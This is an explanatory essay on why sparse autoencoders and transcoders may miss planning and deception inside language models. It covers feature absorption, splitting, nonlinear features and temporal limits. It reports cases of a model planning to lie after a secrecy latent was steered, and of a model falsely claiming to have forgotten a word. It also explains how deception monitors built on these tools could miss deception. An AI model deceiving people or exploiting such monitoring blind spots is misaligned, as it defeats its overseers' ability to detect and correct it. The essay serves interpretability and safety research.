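# Which Kinds of Model Cognition Dictionary Learning Methods Miss

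## How dictionary learning reads a model, and four ways it can miss something

Dictionary learning is a family of methods for describing complicated data as sums of simple parts. An algorithm learns a long list of parts, called the dictionary, from many examples, so that adding up a few of the parts roughly rebuilds any example. Neuroscientists have long used the idea to model how brains process sensory input. Since about 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what neural networks compute internally, have applied it to language models. They use the network's internal numbers as the data and hope that each part will stand for something a person can name, such as a bridge, a bug in a program, or sadness.

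Researchers have used the main dictionary learning tools, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders, to find many recognisable concepts inside large models. It is much less clear whether these tools can find everything. This matters most for planning and deception, which people who check AI systems for danger most want to detect. If dictionary learning misses these only because today's dictionaries are too small, larger ones would fix the problem, but if it misses them because of how the method works, finding no sign of them is little evidence that they are absent.

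### Where a language model keeps its numbers

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The space has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

Most large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that underlies much of the later work. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing of its own.

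Two kinds of layer do the writing. Attention layers move information between tokens: each attention head computes how heavily the current token should draw on itself and each earlier one, then copies over a transformed piece of their streams. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one token at a time, passing the stream through a wide bank of simple nonlinear units, the neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one block of a transformer as two additions:

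x_mid = x_pre + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

### Features, directions and superposition

Most neurons in language models do not seem to have a single meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So researchers look for a different unit, which they call a feature.

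Nobody has a fully satisfying definition of the word. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tried three. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since it would count a blend of cats and cars as a feature on a par with cats. "A property that humans understand" is too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold may well use a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. They settled, without much attachment, on a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. What matters for the present question is that a feature belongs to the model, whether or not any tool has found it. The items that a tool learns are latents, and a latent may or may not match a feature. (Much of the literature calls both of them features, which makes it hard even to say that a tool has missed one.)

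The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent features as directions, and that an activation is the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The hypothesis only requires the step from features to activation to be linear, so a feature can still be a complicated function of the text. The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis is that a typical layer starts by taking weighted sums of its input, so a neuron can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. Otherwise, picking it out takes several layers. This is a reason to expect linear features, but it doesn't prove that all features are linear. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, point to circular representations in real models and to a weaker form of the hypothesis,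 in which only some features are linear.

If feature directions had to be perpendicular, a model could store no more features than it has dimensions. In superposition, the model stores more by using directions that overlap slightly. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, and this interference stays low only if features rarely occur together. How much superposition real models use is still in dispute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*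 (2026) reports that many transcoder latents correspond closely to individual neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small separate network that tries to undo superposition. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of latent strengths f, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E holds one row of weights for each latent, D holds one column for each latent (its direction), and b and c are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of them to make this loss small, averaged over millions or billions of activations:

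loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The directions in D have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents and sets the others to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own activation threshold. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on an input.

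A toy case with two dimensions and three latents shows the machinery at work. Let the model store three features along the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose training has found all three, the encoder's rows are the same three vectors, the offsets are zero and λ is 0.1. Now feed in the activation (−1.1, 1.7). The encoder's products are −1.1, 2.02 and −0.7, and after the ReLU only latent 2 is active, at 2.02. The decoder rebuilds (−1.212, 1.616). What remains, (0.112, 0.084), is the reconstruction error, with a squared length of 0.0196. Adding the penalty of 0.202 gives a loss of 0.2216. (The loss would be slightly lower, 0.2191, if latent 2 fired at 1.97. The penalty therefore rewards an SAE for understating every strength a little, which researchers call shrinkage.)

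The reading gets worse when two features are active. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.4, 0.8), and the encoder gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0. These are the right latents, but at only 40% of their true strengths. If all three features are present, at strengths 1.2, 1 and 1, the activation is exactly (0, 0), and no method could distinguish this from no features being active. Two numbers aren't enough to determine three unknown strengths in general. As Bricken and colleagues stress, recovery is possible only because most features are off most of the time.

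The SAE's encoder is also deliberately weak. A stronger search algorithm might find features in the activations that the model itself cannot use, whereas an SAE can compute roughly what one of the model's own MLP layers can.

### Transcoders

A transcoder keeps the two equations of the SAE and changes the target. Its input is the input of an MLP layer, and its loss compares x̂ with what the MLP writes:

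loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

An SAE describes what is present at one place in the model, and a transcoder describes what one layer does. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders for tracing circuits, the chains of steps behind a particular behaviour. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, working out how an earlier latent drives a later one involves many neurons, and the answer holds only for the input being studied. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct influence is the earlier latent's strength on that input multiplied by the overlap between its decoder direction and the later latent's encoder row. The overlap is the same for every input. In a blind comparison of 50 latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, they rated 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable. Dictionaries have grown since then, and each layer's transcoder in *Latent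 Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) has 163,840 latents.

Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads from one layer and helps rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones, so a single latent can stand for work that the model spreads over several layers. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a CLT and uses the result to draw attribution graphs, which show how the active latents influence one another and the output on one prompt.

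*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) formulates all of these tools as one problem, the sparse prediction of one set of activations from another. Any weakness in that problem therefore affects all of them.

### How a latent gets its name

Training produces directions and strengths but doesn't describe what each latent represents. To describe a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and look for what those passages have in common. With millions of latents, there are too many passages for people to read, so a second language model writes the descriptions. It can also test a description, either by using it to predict how strongly the latent will activate on new text or by rating how well the passages that activate the latent fit the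 description.

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied these methods to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was then selling to the public. The researchers trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. When the researchers set this latent to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another latent fired on many kinds of programming errors, including misspelt variables and division by zero. There were also latents for sycophancy, treacherous turns and secrecy. Turning up the secrecy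 latent led the model to plan, in its scratchpad, to lie to the user.

Scaling Monosemanticity used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well passages matched the labels of a few chosen latents, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations almost always matched the labels, and weak ones matched less often. It was harder to test whether a latent fires every time its concept comes up, which someone who wants to use the latent as an alarm needs to know.

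### Four ways to miss something

A researcher using a dictionary may fail to find something a model represents for any of four quite different reasons.

The dictionary may have *omitted* the feature. If we remove latent 3 from the toy example and feed in (−1.2, −1.6), which is feature 3 at strength 2, neither remaining latent fires, and the whole activation ends up in the reconstruction error. Later layers can still use this information, although the dictionary's description leaves it out.

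A *fragmented* feature is one that the dictionary captures but splits across several latents. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each narrower than the original. Anyone who watches only one of the eleven will miss most of what the model represents about the city. A dictionary can also capture a concept without giving it its own latent. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City.

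Other things are *out of scope*, meaning they happen in a part of the computation that the dictionary does not decompose. Attention is the standard case. When Dunefsky and colleagues trace influence through an attention head, they take the head's attention score as given. The trace can therefore show what the head copied, but not why it attended to that token rather than another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later extended attribution graphs with a separate method for explaining attention patterns.

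Finally, a latent may represent the relevant cognition but go *unrecognised* because of its label. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do, and Claude claimed to have done so. Just before the false reply, a latent was active that responds most strongly to passages about people facing dilemmas. Forcing it to twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it cannot forget things, so the latent causally affected the false reply. But its label is "internal conflicts and dilemmas", and a person searching the labels for lies would have missed it.

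### Misses that a larger dictionary would fix, and misses that it would not

A miss is structural if more latents, more data or more training of the same method would not remove it, and contingent if they would. The clearest example of a contingent miss involves London's boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet can list them all, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was likely to contain a latent for a concept if the concept was common enough in the text. The frequency required fell as the dictionary grew, roughly as one over the number of working latents, meaning those that ever fired. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents, and the largest dictionary had about 12 million.

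A larger dictionary would fix a contingent miss in principle, but the computation required may make that impractical. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in the model, and that finding them all with their methods would take much more computation than training the model had.

Structural misses come from what the method assumes or rewards. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that in an optimal dictionary no latent fires only when some other latent is also active. Such a dictionary therefore cannot contain both a general latent for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) and a latent for a special case of base64, even if that arrangement is natural for the model. The training objective breaks such hierarchies up, which is one source of feature splitting and feature absorption.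 The assumption of linearity is another possible source, and *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) lists it among the limits that SAEs inherit from the theory behind them. Engels and colleagues also found a warning sign in the middle layers of two models, where part of the reconstruction error stays roughly constant as dictionaries widen.

Omission is often contingent, but fragmentation can be structural, and a larger dictionary may make it worse, as when San Francisco is split across eleven features. No dictionary of any size can capture what is out of scope, though a different tool may. Neither "contingent" nor "structural" fits an unrecognised latent well, because the dictionary has captured the feature and the failure is in the labelling.

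### The thesis, and what "distributed" means

"Distributed" has at least four meanings here, and on the most familiar one, it doesn't follow that sparse methods miss planning and deception because they are distributed. The suspicion that they do is still somewhat intuitive and worth testing. A lie involves what the model represents as true, what it is about to write, and some reason for the gap between them, and it would be a little surprising if one direction represented all of that.

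A feature may be distributed over dimensions, with a little of it in each of thousands of neurons. SAEs are designed to find such features. When Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of latents with every neuron in the earlier layers, 82% of the latents had no neuron that correlated with them above 0.3. The fact that no single neuron represents a feature is therefore no reason to expect an SAE to miss it.

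A concept spread over many latents is hard to find, because each latent a person reads covers only part of it. This can happen when the training objective splits the concept, when the model represents it along a curve and each latent covers a short stretch, or when the concept is a combination of simpler ones.

Dictionary learning can also miss how a computation is distributed over tokens, because an SAE takes one activation at a time. If a model holds part of a plan at one token and part at another, the dictionary can at best show both parts, without marking that they belong together. Linking them takes an attribution graph, which has to trace the connection through attention.

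A model can also spread its computation across layers. Templeton and colleagues suspected that large models spread many features over several layers, since little in training favors keeping a feature in one. Training an SAE on the residual stream avoids some of this problem, because the stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, but the SAE still misses what later layers add. Cross-layer transcoders are meant to address the rest.

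A strong argument against the thesis is that a model must write anything it computes and uses later somewhere readable. Layers communicate only through the residual stream, and each begins by taking weighted sums of it. If a plan made at layer 10 affects layer 30, it must be in some token's stream in between, in a form later layers can read, so a simple tool should be able to read it too. One example gives this argument limited support. Given a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Claude 3 Sonnet answered Sacramento. Among the five latents that mattered most to the answer, Templeton and colleagues found ones for the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles and California, so the intermediate steps of the inference appeared as separate, nameable latents. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the middle layer showed no interesting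 steps. The Lakers latent was also only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent the 97th, so a reader who went by activity alone would probably have missed both.

The rival view is persuasive about where information must be, but much weaker on whether a dictionary will list it. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the residual stream has to serve about a hundred times as many neurons on either side as it has dimensions, and they expected this to make it unusually hard to interpret. The model may also need several layers to read a piece of information, in which case that information need not lie along any one direction. And a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, may easily read a plan that the dictionary omits, breaks up or gives a label that nobody would think to check. Refuting the rival view outright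 would require a case in which a model demonstrably uses a plan or a deception and no simple reader can find it anywhere in the stream. The narrower claim, that a simple reader can find it and a sparse dictionary cannot, requires less evidence and would still be a serious problem for anyone who relies on dictionaries alone.

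## What the training objective favours and what it cannot recover

Neither term in an SAE's loss, the reconstruction error or the sparsity penalty, measures whether the latents match the model's features. Researchers hope they will match because the true features should give the sparsest accurate description of the activations. Sometimes they do, but for some ordinary arrangements of features a sparser description exists, and more data or more latents will not prevent training from finding it.

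### How a dog latent absorbs "animal"

Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular unit vectors, a and d. Dogs appear in 20% of inputs, and other animals appear in another 30%. Since every dog is an animal, the activation for a dog is a + d. The activation for a cat is a, leaving out whatever is specific to cats.

A person would design a dictionary with one latent for each feature. Two latents fire on a dog and one on a cat, so the average L0 is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7.

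Now suppose the animal latent's encoder row changes from a to a − d, and the dog latent's decoder direction changes from d to a + d. On a cat, the animal latent fires at (a − d)·a = 1, the dog latent stays off, and the decoder rebuilds a. On a dog, the animal latent gets (a − d)·(a + d) = 1 − 1 = 0, the dog latent fires at 1, and the decoder rebuilds a + d. The reconstruction is still perfect, but no input activates more than one latent, so the average L0 falls to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

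*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this effect feature absorption and proved that training can reach it by a continuous path along which the loss keeps falling. If we make only a fraction δ of the change, the reconstruction is still perfect and the average total strength of the latents is 0.7 − 0.2δ. The proof lets the dog latent's decoder direction grow longer than one. If we hold its length at one, the dog latent has to fire at √2 and the total falls only to 0.58, but it still falls at every step.

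This can mislead someone looking for the model's concept of an animal. The altered latent never fires without an animal, so its precision is perfect, but it fires on only 30 of every 50 inputs that contain one, so its recall is 60%. The passages that activate it most strongly are about cats, horses and fish. The label "animals" fits them all, and the list doesn't reveal that the latent misses every dog. Switching the latent off in a passage about dogs changes nothing, because the dictionary now supplies the animal direction through the dog latent. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use "animal" there. The dictionary has fragmented the feature without omitting any of it. Similarly, if a kind of deception is common enough to have its own latent, a monitor on the general "deception" latent would miss that kind.

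Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models by studying a concept with known answers, the first letter of a word. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its open model Gemma 2. One latent appears to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81 out of a possible 1. But it stays off for the word "short", where a latent for that particular word fires instead. The "short" latent points about a fifth as much along the S direction as the main latent does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the "short" latent badly hurt the model's ability to name the letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first subtracted the S direction from it.

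*A is for Absorption* reports absorption in all of the hundreds of language model SAEs tested, with more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent has taken over. Spelling is an unusual concept, and these experiments can't show how often absorption affects more abstract ones.

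Even partial overlap between two features can weaken a latent's response. In a toy model where the narrower feature appeared with the broader one 95% of the time, the broader feature's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 whenever both were present, so a detector with a threshold of 0.7 would have missed all of those cases.

### Splitting, and features that always occur together

Feature splitting replaces a general latent with more specific ones, as happened with San Francisco. Absorption keeps the general latent but stops it firing on cases that have their own latent, so a latent for animals narrows to "animals that have no latent of their own". Dorrell's condition, that no latent fires only when another is active, explains both. In each case a hierarchy becomes a set of mutually exclusive categories, which is stable under the training objective. A dictionary with no hierarchy is therefore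 not evidence that the model has none.

The proof is for an idealised problem in which no encoder restricts the latents, but a real SAE also seems to satisfy the condition. Dorrell tested about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, and found no violations on web text from the same source as the SAE's training data. Some pairs violated the condition on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and these pairs tended to be hierarchical.

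A small calculation shows why splitting continues as dictionaries grow. Take an activation 3u + 4v, where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. Two latents along u and v would fire at 3 and 4, for a total of 7. A single latent pointing along the activation would reconstruct it by firing at 5, so the penalty favours the single latent if there are latents to spare. Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, splitting continues until each ray of data, meaning each direction in which activations lie from the dictionary's offset, has its own latent. Such a dictionary is close to a list of its training examples, so it explains little.

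Even with unlimited width, a dictionary can omit a feature that the model represents faintly. Suppose the dictionary leaves an error of length r in some direction. Firing a new latent there at a small strength f lowers the squared error by about 2rf and adds λf to the penalty, so it reduces the loss only if r is greater than λ/2. With λ at 0.1, an error shorter than 0.05 remains. Dorrell proves more generally that once every remaining error is below the threshold, no further latent can lower the loss. A smaller λ lowers this threshold but makes more latents active. Whether an optimal dictionary can omit a feature also depends on how the feature varies with the existing latents. It can omit one that varies widely whether or not any given latent is active, but if it has a dog latent, it cannot omit "labrador", which appears only with dogs.

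Even unrelated features may end up in shared latents. Suppose each input to a model combines one of two colours with one of two shapes. Four latents for red, blue, circle and square describe every input with two active latents, while four latents for the combinations, such as "red circle", describe it with only one. *Tree SAE* (2026) lists this problem as feature composition. With ten colours and ten shapes, the combinations would need 100 latents instead of 20, so here again a larger dictionary makes room for the less useful description.

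All of these results depend on the sparsity penalty, and a different objective might avoid them. But no objective can separate features that always occur together in the same proportion. If "animal" and "dog", with directions a and d, always appeared together at equal strength, every activation would be a multiple of a + d. A model with one feature along a + d would produce the same activations, so nobody could tell the two models apart from activations alone.

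This is the extreme case of a general problem. For any dictionary W and list of strengths z, we can choose an invertible matrix M and write

W z = (W M)(M⁻¹ z),

which is a different dictionary with different strengths and the same activation. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out, some further assumption has to pick one description from the many. Sparsity can do the job only if the inputs vary in which features are on. A researcher who suspects that two features have merged can sometimes fix this with new text in which one occurs without the other. But that means suspecting it first, and if a model's intention to mislead always came with its representation of the person it was misleading, an ordinary training corpus would give no hint that there were two things to find.

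### When theory promises recovery

Several groups have studied when an SAE will find the real features if the linear representation hypothesis is true. The conditions they have found are strict.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derived an exact solution for what SAEs learn and concluded that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features fully unless those features are extremely sparse. According to Dorrell, their guarantee also requires every pair of feature directions to be at least 90 degrees apart. A space holds at most twice as many such directions as it has dimensions, far fewer than superposition allows. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues' tiny network learned does not meet this requirement, because its neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart.

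Tang and colleagues allow a little positive overlap, but assume that features occur independently and that each is almost always off. The loss then nearly separates into one term for each feature, and a dictionary of the true features brings it close to zero. Unfortunately, so do other dictionaries. With more latents than features, there are many solutions, and some of them reconstruct the activations perfectly without matching a single true feature. (The loss in this theorem measures reconstruction only, with sparsity coming from the activation function, so an explicit penalty would rule some of these solutions out.)

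Training can also get stuck before it reaches a good solution. Tang and colleagues' smallest example has two features and two latents. One latent fires for both features and outputs their average, and the other never fires. A perfect dictionary exists, but small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone do not help. Restarting dead latents is a standard remedy, and it lowered the final loss when Tang and colleagues tried it on an SAE for a model with eight billion parameters. This failure depends on how training happens to go, unlike absorption, where the wrong latents give the lowest loss.

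They also built a synthetic test with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, each absent 99% of the time. A TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features, a transcoder 24%, and a ReLU SAE none. The ReLU SAE's result is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because it had 2,787 active latents when only about ten features were active on a typical input, so it had hardly learned a sparse description. The transcoder had only about 51 active latents, so its low score is more worrying for people who use transcoders to trace circuits.

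The extreme sparsity assumption concerns how often a feature occurs across all the data, and plans and lies may be rare enough to satisfy it. The independence assumption looks much harder to satisfy, because a plan occurs together with a goal and steps towards it, and a lie occurs together with a representation of the truth.

Neither Dorrell's conditions nor the guarantees above establish how much of the failure is due to the objective rather than the encoder, the optimiser or a shortage of data. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) examines this question using a model in which features are rays that add together in positive amounts. It finds that the objective leads to merging and splitting even with unlimited data. Absorption develops in sequence, as the latents chosen early change what remains for the others to explain. The paper also distinguishes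 recovering a feature's direction from recovering the pattern of inputs on which the feature is active. In general, neither implies the other. The absorbed animal latent, for example, has exactly the right decoder direction but the wrong activation pattern, so steering with it could produce the expected behaviour even though it is unreliable for detecting when the feature is present.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* offers a weaker guarantee that does not require linearity. It shows that even when individual factors cannot be recovered, the factors shared by two groups of observed variables can be separated from those that affect only one group. But the proof assumes a smooth process in which different factors always produce different observations, and it isn't obvious that a model in superposition satisfies this assumption.

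### What shapes an encoder can pick out

Some limits come from the encoder rather than the training objective. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each kind of encoder builds in an assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space.

A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model represents a concept along one direction, with the value 0 when the concept is absent, 1 when it is mild and 3 when it is severe. A latent that fires above 2 isolates the severe form. No single boundary isolates the mild form, because firing above 0.5 includes the severe cases and firing below 2 includes every input where the concept is absent. Using these SAEs assumes that one flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others. The linear representation hypothesis doesn't ensure this, since the concept in this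 example does lie along a single direction.

A TopK latent competes with the others for one of k places, which allows more flexible boundaries. It can separate concepts that differ in angle. But the SAE uses k latents for every input, which builds in the assumption that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with an F1 score of 1 for clusters that a flat cut could isolate, but none above 0.5 for the other clusters. In a second test, with clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, the TopK SAE's error on a cluster fell below 20% only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension.

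A different SAE architecture can avoid these limits. The same researchers designed one, SpaDE, whose latents respond to an activation's distance from learned reference points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first test and adjusted the number of active latents to the dimension in the second. But it assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can produce latents that are too specialised. The experiments also used only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas deception can occur alongside other concepts because a model can deceive someone about any subject.

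### Is the encoder or the dictionary to blame?

An SAE's encoder estimates every strength in a single step. Classical sparse coding is slower because it takes one activation and a fixed dictionary, then adjusts the strengths repeatedly until the loss stops falling. If the quick encoder were the main weakness of SAEs, researchers could keep their existing dictionaries and swap in the slower method.

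Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulated activations by mixing between 50 and 10,000 known features into fewer dimensions, with a few features active at a time. They held out certain combinations of features from training and used them to test whether a method could tell if one particular feature was above 0.5. FISTA, a standard sparse coding algorithm, reached about 97% accuracy on these combinations for every number of features tested when it was given the true dictionary. It did not meaningfully improve on an SAE's own encoder when it was given the dictionary the SAE had learned, because the learned directions were substantially wrong.

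With 100 features, the SAEs stayed well behind a classical method that also uses FISTA while learning its dictionary, however many training examples they had. The classical method's correlation with the true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 examples. However, it scaled poorly. It beat a linear probe on unfamiliar combinations with up to 500 features, but its correlation had dropped to about 0.3 with 10,000 features.

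The classical method averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight text classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B activations, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a probe on the raw activations. The margins are small, and none of the tasks tests new combinations of concepts. The results mainly show that the method is practical with 16,384 latents.

In this simulation, where the features have no hierarchy, the result with the true dictionary shows that a sparse description can work and that the hard part is learning it. In the dog example, a perfect learning algorithm would still arrive at the absorbed dictionary, because that dictionary has the lower loss. Real models presumably have both problems, and better optimisation addresses only the difficulty of learning.

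The same paper weakens the argument that a simple reader must be able to find whatever the model uses. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a sparse search could recover a million concepts, with 100 active at once, from about 920 dimensions, while a linear reader would need about 20,000. A typical transformer has around 4,096. A concept can therefore lie along a direction and still overlap too much with the others for a weighted sum to read it reliably. But the estimate is for reading all million concepts, and a model may well store the ones it relies on most with less overlap.

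### A loss that ignores the order of the tokens

An SAE's training loss treats each token's activation separately, so shuffling the activations in the training data would not change the total loss. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes this in terms of probability. Standard SAEs assume that the latents at each token are independent of those at every other token and follow the same distribution throughout a text. In particular, they assume that the typical number of active concepts stays the same from the beginning of a text to the end.

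Language models behave differently. Lubana and colleagues found that, in two models, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rises steadily through a text. They also found that activations at the previous 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activations.

*Priors in Time* proves that if a fixed budget of active latents is no larger than the local dimension of the activations, neighbouring activations must sometimes switch on different sets of latents, even when the reconstruction is good. Curved representations raise the same difficulty, for reasons unrelated to time. An earlier workshop version of the paper reports that SAEs get worse at both reconstruction and recovering concepts as a text goes on.

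The researchers split Gemma-2-2B's activations into a part that changes slowly over a text and a part that changes quickly. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents scored about 0.36 against the slow part and 0.54 against the fast part. In stories, the latents tended to group tokens by word rather than by event. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, they grouped the words according to the misleading first reading.

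Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, first predicts as much of each activation as it can from the preceding tokens, then uses sparse latents to describe only the remainder. The predicted part scored 0.75 against the slow signal, and it tracked the events in the stories and the correct reading of the sentence. There is also some causal evidence. Gemma-2-2B can learn an arbitrary map of connected words from a long random walk around it. When the representation of the last word was replaced with that of another place on the map, using the predicted part, the model's next-word outputs changed as the map required for four of nine places. The same test failed for all nine places with every other type of latent code.

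Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructs activations about as well as ordinary SAEs do. If SAEs left most of the slowly changing information in their reconstruction error, we would expect the temporal method to do better. Most of that information is therefore probably present in the SAEs' latents, but fragmented.

This makes a plan that lasts many tokens harder to capture, but not impossible. A single SAE latent may stay active from when a model forms a plan until it carries it out. But the loss doesn't reward this continuity, so training will favour a different set of latents on each token if that reconstructs the activations slightly better. A reader would then find only pieces of the plan, scattered over a long passage. A fixed number of latents also has to leave out more late in a long text, when the model is keeping track of more. Lubana and colleagues worked with stories, 350-token dialogues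 and 500-token walks, and the problem could be quite different over the much longer texts produced when an AI agent pursues a goal.

### What the repairs change

Dorrell's proof rules out hierarchies only for the plain objective, so it does not cover methods that change the objective. *Tree SAE* makes learning a hierarchy an explicit aim. Matryoshka SAEs add up the reconstruction error at several levels of sparsity, so the strongest few latents must reconstruct the input tolerably well on their own. This encourages the SAE to keep general latents. In Tang and colleagues' synthetic test, a Matryoshka SAE recovered 84% of the features, slightly fewer than a TopK SAE. The features in that test were independent and had no hierarchy to preserve, so the result does not count against Matryoshka SAEs as a fix for absorption.

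To address insufficient sparsity, Cui and colleagues reweight the reconstruction loss so that training concentrates more on the underlying features and less on the mixture in which they appear. They report latents that are easier to interpret and closer to having a single meaning. Unlike reweighting, Temporal Feature Analysis makes the latents at different tokens depend on one another, but the part it predicts from context is not sparse, so it does not give a list of latents that a person can name. The method also worked poorly on a deeper layer of Llama, Meta's open model, where the sparse part accounted for most of the description.

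Tang and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy for ambiguity, which they call feature anchoring. It fixes some latents to directions that researchers already know and lets training find the rest. On the synthetic test, anchoring raised the TopK SAE's recovery from 85% to 88% and the transcoder's from 24% to 25%. For real data, they get the anchors by averaging the activations of labelled examples. An auditor with enough examples of a model deceiving someone could do the same for deception, but would then be supplying the concept that the dictionary was meant to discover.

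## Curved and nonlinear representations, and what a dictionary makes of them

Absorption, splitting and merged features can all occur when every feature lies along its own direction. Some features in real models don't lie along a single direction, and a dictionary of directions has to approximate them in pieces. Researchers disagree about how far such features undermine the linear representation hypothesis, and part of the disagreement is about what "linear representation" means. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* identifies at least three distinct meanings of the term in the literature.

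### Strong, weak and multidimensional versions

On the strong version of the hypothesis, every feature is a direction, so a complete list of directions would fully describe what the model represents. On the weak version, some features are directions and others may take any form. Smith (2024) draws this distinction in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, and thinks considerable evidence now supports the weak version but calls the strong one "much more speculative". Finding thousands of linear features does not rule out nonlinear ones, especially if the search tools can only find linear ones.

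The strong version remains in use mainly as a working assumption in the design of SAEs, which give each latent exactly one direction. Bricken and colleagues worked with that assumption but speculated that some features might form curved families.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a version in between. A feature may need several numbers instead of one, and it then occupies a small subspace, such as a plane. The activation is still a sum:

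x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Here each f is a short list of numbers, and each V contains the few directions along which the model writes them. If every list has only one number, this is the original hypothesis.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah defends linearity in this broader sense and considers the claim that each feature is one-dimensional the less important part of the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense, because each lies in a small linear subspace. Their evidence therefore counts against the strong version of the hypothesis, but not against Olah's.

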